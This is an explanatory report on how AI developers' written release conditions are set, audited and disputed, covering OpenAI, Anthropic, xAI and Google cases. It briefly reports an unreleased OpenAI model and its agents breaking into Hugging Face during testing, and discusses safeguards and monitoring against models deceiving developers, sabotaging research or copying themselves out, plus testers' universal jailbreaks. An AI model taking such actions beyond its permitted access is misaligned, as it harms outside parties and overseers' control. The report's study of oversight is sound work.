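# Enforcing written release conditions for AI models: audit, separation of duties and release gates

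## What is a release condition, and who decides that it has been met?

A release condition is a written statement that something must be true before a company makes an AI model available to a stated group of users. It might concern the tests that staff must run, the safeguards they must have in place or the people who must approve. The companies that build the most capable models each set out their conditions in a safety framework, a policy that the company writes, publishes and can amend. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. These frameworks were voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish documents of this kind.

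### One condition, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a typical release condition. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy models that reach its High capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Read with the surrounding text, this condition has five elements: a trigger, the evidence required, a person who decides, a consequence if the condition is unmet, and any exceptions the company allows itself.

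The trigger is the event that makes the condition apply, here a model reaching a stated level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two such levels. A High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented new ones. The company applies the levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

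Evidence has to show whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards (misuse filters, access limits, monitoring) reduce the risk enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, two types of report inform OpenAI's deployment decisions, and one of them describes the safeguards and assesses how well they work. OpenAI promised in 2025 to strengthen its requirements for "sufficiently", but whoever applies the word still has to use judgement.

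At OpenAI, three groups are involved in that judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different functions, recommends the safeguards that a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Leadership can therefore overrule its advisers without breaking the rule.

If a model at the High level does not meet the condition, OpenAI does not deploy it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

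An exception allows a company, in specified circumstances, to proceed without meeting the condition as first written. For example, OpenAI's 2025 text lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A waiver is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed with a condition unmet. An auditor would report a deviation if the company did not follow the rule, whatever the reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell a waiver from a deviation because they may never see the record that distinguishes them.

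### The texts in force

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had judged the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building and was rewriting it. No replacement seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains in force, at least on paper. Press accounts still confuse it with its predecessor. Help Net Security, for example, listed harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas in August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out.

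OpenAI has since described new reviews and stricter requirements that go beyond the Preparedness Framework, but it has done so in a series of posts, which are a weaker basis for an audit than a framework. In May 2026 it also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, though OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. Anyone checking a release therefore has to decide first which framework to check it against.

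The latest version found of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. For each capability threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Earlier versions promised adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did, but Anthropic ended that promise in February 2026.

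| Element | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| Evidence | Two types of report, one of them on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a public model is significantly more capable |
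| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation; a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well |
| If unmet | No deployment at High; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A commitment to delay in two scenarios only, both for highly capable models and both dependent on competitors |
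| Exceptions | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead; an argument from comparative risk needs board and trust approval |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic sets out its models' abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. It does not publish one with each release, unlike a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer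 decide, and they inform the board and the trust afterwards.

The two scenarios for delay apply to models that cross the automated-research threshold. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Outside those cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, but this is a statement of intent that gives an auditor very little to test.

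### The company decides, including whether the rule applies

In both frameworks, the people who formally decide work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, has an unusual number of roles: proposing changes to the policy, approving deployment decisions under it, interpreting it where it is unclear, and receiving reports that colleagues have broken it. Staff can also send these reports to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and any report about the officer must also go to a board member.

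Anthropic has also loosened its wording on internal review. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), "separate internal reviewers" were to look for weaknesses in a Risk Report. Version 3.4 commits the company only to seeking comprehensive internal feedback. People who did not draft the report may well still give that feedback, but the policy no longer requires their involvement.

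Outside reviewers can comment but don't take part in the decision. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within thirty days. By then the executives have already approved the report, although Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

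Someone must also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers a release condition, and the answer can be unclear. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

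The automated-research threshold has been no easier to apply. Under the current wording, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has reworded this definition twice since February and concedes that it has been hard to apply in practice. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6, it determined that the model fell below the threshold then in use, but admitted that this determination took more subjective assessment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

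A developer can sensibly respond to this ambiguity by acting before the answer is clear. In August 2026, early tests of OpenAI's Astra model left the company unable to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI chose to be cautious, but a developer that prefers to wait for proof can treat a similar threshold as not yet met and claim to have followed its policy.

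### Release happens in steps

Developers widen access to a model gradually, rather than releasing it to everyone on a single day. Internal deployment gives the model to staff only, limited deployment adds chosen outside customers, and general deployment opens it to the public. A release condition can apply to any of these steps, or to the training before them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, when it knows least about how the model behaves. As access widens, it has to rely more on the model's own alignment and the controls around it. The post is less strict than the framework about who decides, because it states that the Safety Advisory Group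 "may" review these determinations.

Internal deployment needs its own conditions because a model used by employees can have broad access. In *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 summarised the November post and reported that OpenAI staff can give internal models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code repositories and infrastructure. A rule that applied only once a model had an outside customer would not cover this access. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including at least those it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within thirty days, but this requirement does not delay the model's deployment.

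OpenAI has proposed a requirement that would apply before release, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it. Until it does, OpenAI has only a guideline for training, so no one could find that it had broken a condition.

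### Three ways to check

A release gate is a point in development that a model may not pass until someone has supplied all the listed evidence and someone has approved it. A gate can catch missing tests and unfinished safeguards, but false or weak evidence will get through unless the approver checks the work behind it.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action among people so that no single person or team can carry it out and conceal it alone. It can stop a product team from skipping a step to meet a launch date, but it offers little protection when everyone whose consent is needed wants the same launch.

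In a compliance audit, someone who did not make the decision checks whether the company followed a written rule. The auditor works from records, after a release or just before it, and can find a late test, a missing report or an approval by the wrong person. An evaluation, by contrast, measures what a model can do or tends to do. A developer can run excellent evaluations and still break its own rule by releasing the model before the results are in.

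### A well-designed rule and a rule that people follow

An auditor can assess a rule's design, which is whether it would achieve its purpose if everyone obeyed it, and its operation, which is whether people did obey it. A good result on one is very little evidence of a good result on the other.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four places where it had fallen short of the letter of its requirements. They include failures of both operation and design. First, the company had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. This was a failure of operation, and it was easy to detect because the rule contained a number. Second, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. This was also a failure of operation, and potentially a worse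 one, because a test that understates a model's ability can leave a threshold untriggered. Third, staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, and the text was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. Fourth, the policy required a sixfold safety margin that the tests in one area were not designed to establish, and Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. This was a failure of design, because the rule required something that staff could not deliver.

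Anthropic was the only one to judge the risk from all four, which it considered minimal, though it deserves some credit for publishing them. For three of the four, its remedy included changing the policy's text. It extended the three-month interval to six months, removed the ambiguity, and acknowledged the problem with the margin. Each change may have been an improvement, but amending a rule after failing to meet it makes the next audit easier to pass. An auditor who checks only whether the rules are being followed would record this as progress.

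In the annual outside review that Anthropic now promises, the reviewer will assess whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but not substantive outcomes. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the right two executives approved a Risk Report on time without judging whether the report's reasoning was sound.

Vague wording also makes a release condition hard to audit. If an auditor wants to test whether OpenAI "sufficiently minimized" a risk, records can show that the advisory group made a recommendation and that leadership accepted it. To check whether the recommendation was right, the auditor would have to redo the judgement, which is closer to disputing the decision than to checking compliance. Precise rules avoid this problem but go out of date, which is why Anthropic found its lists of required controls for future capability levels too rigid and stopped writing them.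 It now asks for a strong argument instead, and acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what a good one looks like.

OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 is closer to something an outsider could test. Constantin reports that the company now requires monitoring that samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within thirty minutes of concerning activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing load, which gives the company a continuing reason to switch it off. An auditor with a list of training runs and the monitoring logs could look for gaps, but someone would still have to estimate which models are capable enough to be on the list. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for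 sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the new rule had been in force, the same underestimate could have exempted the model without anyone breaking the rule.

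## When have releases departed from the written rules?

Reported departures from release conditions go back to 2022, before any developer had published a safety framework. Companies have admitted some of the facts and a few of the breaches. Other cases depend on accounts from employees, directors or trial witnesses. In the rest, critics and the company largely agree on what the company released and when, but disagree on whether the release broke the rule.

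### Missing approvals

The earliest case concerns Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and uses its models in products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies run a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says they have agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reaches one must go through a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". It also says these processes began in 2021 and that the companies have applied them to several models, including GPT-4.

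In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a version of Bing in India with a chatbot named Sydney. On 23 November, a user there posted some of its replies on Microsoft's public support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) reported on the post three months later, after a conversation with a New York Times journalist had made Sydney famous, but could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". The forum post was public, but it did not show whether a safety board had approved the test.

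In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft started testing the new Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this. He said that the India tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

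According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which contradicted part of that denial. The confirmation followed an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people close to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, trusted him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them as writing that memos compiled by OpenAI staff amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Madhyamam reports that they also found Microsoft had run the test without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind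 of completely ignored".

Microsoft has admitted which model it used, about three and a half years after the test. It has still not admitted that the test went ahead without clearance, although Kokotajlo's account and the later investigation agree that it did. The rule itself is also in some doubt. Shaw spoke of a "predecessor" to the safety board in early 2023, while Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021. Both statements could be true if the procedure is older than the current board. An auditor would still have to establish which body had to approve a test in November 2022, and whether a limited trial counted as a first release.

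The New Yorker also reported that Helen Toner, another OpenAI director at the time, found that some features of GPT-4 had not received approval. As a director, Toner could question executives about approvals, which someone reading OpenAI's public documents cannot do. Her finding concerns features rather than the whole model. This distinction matters when writing release conditions, because a safety board can approve a model and never review a later feature that changes what users can do with it.

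A third allegation came out in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said this was incorrect, and that she answered no when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Harrison Dupré does not name the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, may have been describing the same incident when he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

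Molo's version is weaker evidence than Murati's. The Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that he asked an expert witness to assume it was true, and his client, Musk, owns a competing AI company. The expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School paid by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right on the narrow question of compliance, because a company that releases a model without a required review has broken the rule even if no harm results.

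OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a weaker case. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. Many staff were dismayed, although they had expected the model to pass. The report doesn't mention a minimum testing period in the framework, so a week of testing may have been poor practice without breaking the written rules. An auditor could confirm that the tests took place without detecting the problem employees complained about.

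### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one sentence

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a launch as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists the three tests OpenAI uses: professional hacking challenges, a benchmark of weaknesses in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. A model has to pass all three before OpenAI will consider it High, but passing them does not prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, so the company activated the safeguards for that rating.

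The dispute is about which safeguards those are. Some protect against customers misusing the model, and OpenAI put these in place. Others protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Five days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had not put the second kind in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

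OpenAI had addressed the point in a note deep in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that a sentence in the Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The sentence could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

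The wording favours the broad reading. OpenAI itself said the sentence gives the impression that a High rating is enough, and it promised to make the second condition "more explicit" in future versions, which it would hardly have needed to do if the sentence already stated that condition clearly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two other close readers of such policies, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so her article is the accuser's account, but it includes the companies' replies.

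The narrow reading fits the rule's purpose better. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its aims after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. OpenAI made roughly this argument in the card, saying that hacking skill removes one obstacle to such a campaign but the model would also need other abilities. A company could reasonably write that rule. The problem is that OpenAI explained the second condition in the same document that reported the release, instead of amending the framework beforehand.

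Even under the narrow reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these substitutes, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

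OpenAI applied two standards of proof in one release. It assumed that the model had dangerous cybersecurity abilities because it could not rule them out, but that the model lacked dangerous autonomy abilities because it had seen no evidence of them, even though its autonomy tests were weaker. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would probably have applied under either reading.

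OpenAI did have some protection, having begun to monitor its internal use of such models five months earlier. The results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to act against its instructions. But this monitoring happens after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it does not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the broad reading is correct, this concession is close to an admission of deviation. OpenAI did not publicly record a waiver, because on its own reading of the rules it did not need one.

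OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The case remains disputed, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a model is released.

Some of the test results for the safeguards against misuse look worse, but the allegation did not concern those safeguards. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours searching for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a safeguard, and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the six were no reason to delay the launch and that it had sufficiently minimized the risk, partly because jailbreaks take effort to find and its monitoring could still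 catch people who used them. Other experts might well disagree, but the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

### Rules whose reach is in dispute

The Midas Project found a simpler conflict at xAI, Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of dishonesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

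That answer has some logic, since people mostly ask a coding model for software, and its answers to a test of truthfulness may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is greater when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models increasingly do. She cites no exemption for coding models in the framework, and xAI could have included one a week earlier. xAI's defence depends entirely on such an exemption. This is the most straightforward of the disputed cases, because the limit was numerical and the model scored well above it.

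xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it can only fall below the limit, as she says it does, if it measures dishonesty. A result one point under the line complies with the rule. It would also give an auditor good reason to ask how many times xAI ran the test, and with what settings.

Google's case depends on when a change to a model requires new evaluations. Google commits to them in its Frontier Safety Framework when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

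The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, which in its view supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google gave it a separate model card (a document similar to a system card but shorter). Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced model for a week while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations.

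That inference is plausible but unproven. Some of the rise in the score could come from the extra computation that a reasoning mode uses rather than from a new underlying model. But the commitment covers any material increase in performance, so Google's first answer would not have been enough even if it was accurate. The second answer may be enough, because Google promised to evaluate, and if it ran suitable tests before 12 February, it may have kept its promise without publishing anything. Google has the dated test results that would settle the matter.

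OpenAI also relied partly on tests of earlier models when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Hired testers attacked OpenAI's misuse safeguards using earlier versions, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the system card that a newer model could change some results, though probably not by much. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can decide how far to trust the results, whereas Google's first reply left readers to work out which model the evaluations covered.

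The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about the word "publicly". Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from February 2026, required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks "when we publicly deploy" a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic published that discussion on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company had first deployed Mythos Preview to its own staff, then to "a small set of external customers" through a research programme. Outside readers who compared the documents noticed that some of these customers seemed to have had access for weeks before the discussion appeared.

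Whether this was a breach depends on what counts as public. If it means that anyone can sign up, which is the most natural meaning, Anthropic had not publicly deployed Mythos Preview even on 7 April, and the discussion was early. But in the system card, Anthropic appeared to treat the April release as one that required the discussion, although only selected organisations had access. If selected organisations counted as the public in April, it is hard to see why the first partners did not count in March. Anthropic might reply that it drafted the passage when it was still planning a general release, or published the discussion out of caution. Either way, its policy covered internal and public deployment and did not clearly cover anything in between.

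The thirty-day condition for internal models is harder to apply. Version 3.0 limited it to models that Anthropic determined to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could arguably count as significant or not. The policy also set no deadline for the determination, so Anthropic could delay the start of the thirty days by not making a determination. Anthropic changed the wording of the condition in version 3.1, issued on 2 April, but an auditor would have to apply the earlier text because any thirty-day period that began in February had ended by then.

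The argument that Anthropic breached its rules is fairly strong for partner access and weak for internal use. Anthropic has not admitted to either breach, but it has admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk at this level of capability, but that its processes were not rigorous enough for more capable models.

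### Late work

The delay that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 is much better established. The company reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late, along with the three other shortfalls described earlier. Few people outside Anthropic could have discovered the delay, because they would have needed the dates of its internal tests. This is the mildest of the cases and the only one that a company has clearly admitted. A company loses little by admitting to a three-day delay, so the admission is weak evidence that larger departures are rare.

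xAI missed a deadline that outsiders could check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised to adhere to safety frameworks with defined risk thresholds. According to Gallagher, the draft that xAI published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version arrived in August, six months after the company's own deadline. Until then, there was very little in writing against which anyone could have checked an xAI release.

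Gallagher also criticises companies for changing their rules, and her main example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. This is a different complaint, because a company that weakens a rule before a release and then follows the weaker version has not departed from its written rules.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | Type of departure | Who found it | Standing |
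|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Missing approval | Employee, then journalists | Use of GPT-4 admitted; missing approval reported |
| GPT-4 features | Missing approval | Board member | Reported |
| OpenAI model said to have skipped a safety board | Missing approval | Senior executive, under oath | Alleged in testimony |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Compressed testing | Employees | Reported; no broken rule identified |
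| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed October 2024 | Lateness and incomplete testing | The company | Admitted |
| xAI's safety framework, 2025 | Lateness | Outside reader | Reported |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Disputed scope | Outside reader | Score exceeds the limit; xAI says the limit did not apply |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed wording | The company noted the ambiguity; outside reader alleged the breach | Disputed |
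| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Disputed scope | Outside reader | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Disputed scope and lateness | Outside reader | Alleged; not admitted |

Insiders revealed every missing approval, and outside readers raised every dispute over wording or scope. Companies publish their frameworks, system cards and some test scores, so a careful reader can compare them within days, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies rarely publish the minutes or sign-offs of their safety boards, so the public generally has to wait for an insider to reveal a missing approval, which took about eighteen months in the India case.

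The table cannot show how often developers break their rules, because it contains only departures that someone noticed and made public, and there is no count of the releases that complied. A missing approval, or a badly run test that a company reported as complete, would not appear unless someone involved disclosed it.

The table is also a poor guide to which developer behaves worst. Critics can readily show that a company broke its rules if it sets a numerical limit and publishes its scores, as xAI did, but they can hardly do so if it promises only to act responsibly. Anthropic appears twice partly because it publishes detailed commitments and reported some of its own failures. The Midas Project, a small group, raised most of the recent allegations, so the sample also reflects what it chose to look at, and a company it does not follow closely could seem to have a clean record.

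Developers may not know about their own departures from the rules either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That incident happened during testing rather than after a release, but the same gap in monitoring could prevent a company from noticing that it had breached its own release conditions.

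## Why does a written rule give way when nobody independent checks it?

A company may break a release condition simply because keeping it costs more. Economists treat this as a problem of monitoring and punishment, an approach that Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces back at least to work by Gary Becker and George Stigler in 1974. In the simplest version, a developer that looks only at money complies when

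p × L > C

where p is the chance that someone detects a breach, L is the developer's total loss if caught, and C is the cost of complying.

### The price of a two-week delay

Take a hypothetical developer whose safety tests would delay a release by 14 days, at a cost of $10 million a day, so that C is $140 million. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer comes out ahead by skipping the tests even if detection is certain (p = 1). The fine would then deter it only if the delay were shorter than 2.4 hours. If the chance of detection is one in five (p = 0.2), the total loss from being caught has to exceed $700 million ($140 million ÷ 0.2) for compliance to pay. The $1 million figure is the maximum fine per violation under California's law, and Gallagher considers that amount too small to deter companies of this size.

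The daily cost is invented. C would be smaller if a delay only postponed revenue, and larger if a rival launched first and kept the customers. The chance of detection also depends on which condition is broken, and is much lower for a missing approval than for a published score above a published limit.

Real developers can lose much more than a fine. Customers may leave, courts may award damages, and regulators and recruits may trust the company less. An economist could add these losses to L, but only as rough guesses. Conscience is harder to include, because some staff follow a rule even when they know that nobody will check.

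Some evidence suggests that reputation and conscience matter. Holden Karnofsky helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's models resist certain jailbreaks better than they would have without such a policy. Many teams with other priorities had to build filters into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. When someone proposed changing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a published report.

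Karnofsky is describing his own employer and a project he worked on, but the account is plausible. No outsider could have stopped Anthropic from weakening the filters, but the prospect of embarrassment seems to have been enough to deter it. The target was also achievable, which helped. Anthropic says it put these safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and when C is small, L doesn't have to be very large.

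### Pressure on the finding

The inequality assumes that everyone knows the condition applies. In practice, the developer usually has to determine first whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it incurs C only if it finds that the model has. The easiest way to avoid C may therefore be to find that the model is below the threshold.

Karnofsky felt this pressure as Anthropic prepared for the next tier of safeguards. The old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds for weapons or automated research. He thought this could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He says he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable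 calls.

The first part of this account is fairly credible because it is awkward for his employer, although it also supports the policy change he was defending. The second part is the opinion of someone involved in the process, and outsiders lack the records to confirm it. Even without lying, staff under this kind of pressure might choose an easier test, ask for more data before reaching an unwelcome conclusion, or stop looking once they have a welcome one, and each choice could seem reasonable to the person making it.

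This makes large penalties less useful than the inequality implies. A heavier penalty for releasing a model past a threshold without safeguards also gives the developer a stronger reason not to find that the model is past it. Karnofsky's answer is to soften the consequences. He expects staff to be more honest in Anthropic's new Risk Reports because a finding of high risk no longer commits the company to a pause. Another answer is to have someone who would not face the consequences make the finding, or at least check it. Karnofsky also favours outside review, but regards it as experimental.

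### Who settles an ambiguity

Unclear wording gives the developer a second way to avoid a rule. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1, each company chose a reading of its own rule that allowed the release. Each may have sincerely believed its reading, since people with a stake in a question tend to find the convenient answer more convincing. Nobody else had the authority to reject that reading.

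Companies do sometimes choose the stricter option when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons despite ambiguous test results, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its High rating in cybersecurity without proof that the model warranted it. In both cases, the company already had suitable safeguards or could build them without giving up the release. So few cases can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that companies are more cautious when they can still release the model.

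The security half of Anthropic's stricter standard shows how hard it can be to separate interpretation from self-interest. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working under state control. It called the amendment minor and activated the standard that same month. The narrower standard may well have been sensible, but Anthropic decided what the standard meant just before having to meet it.

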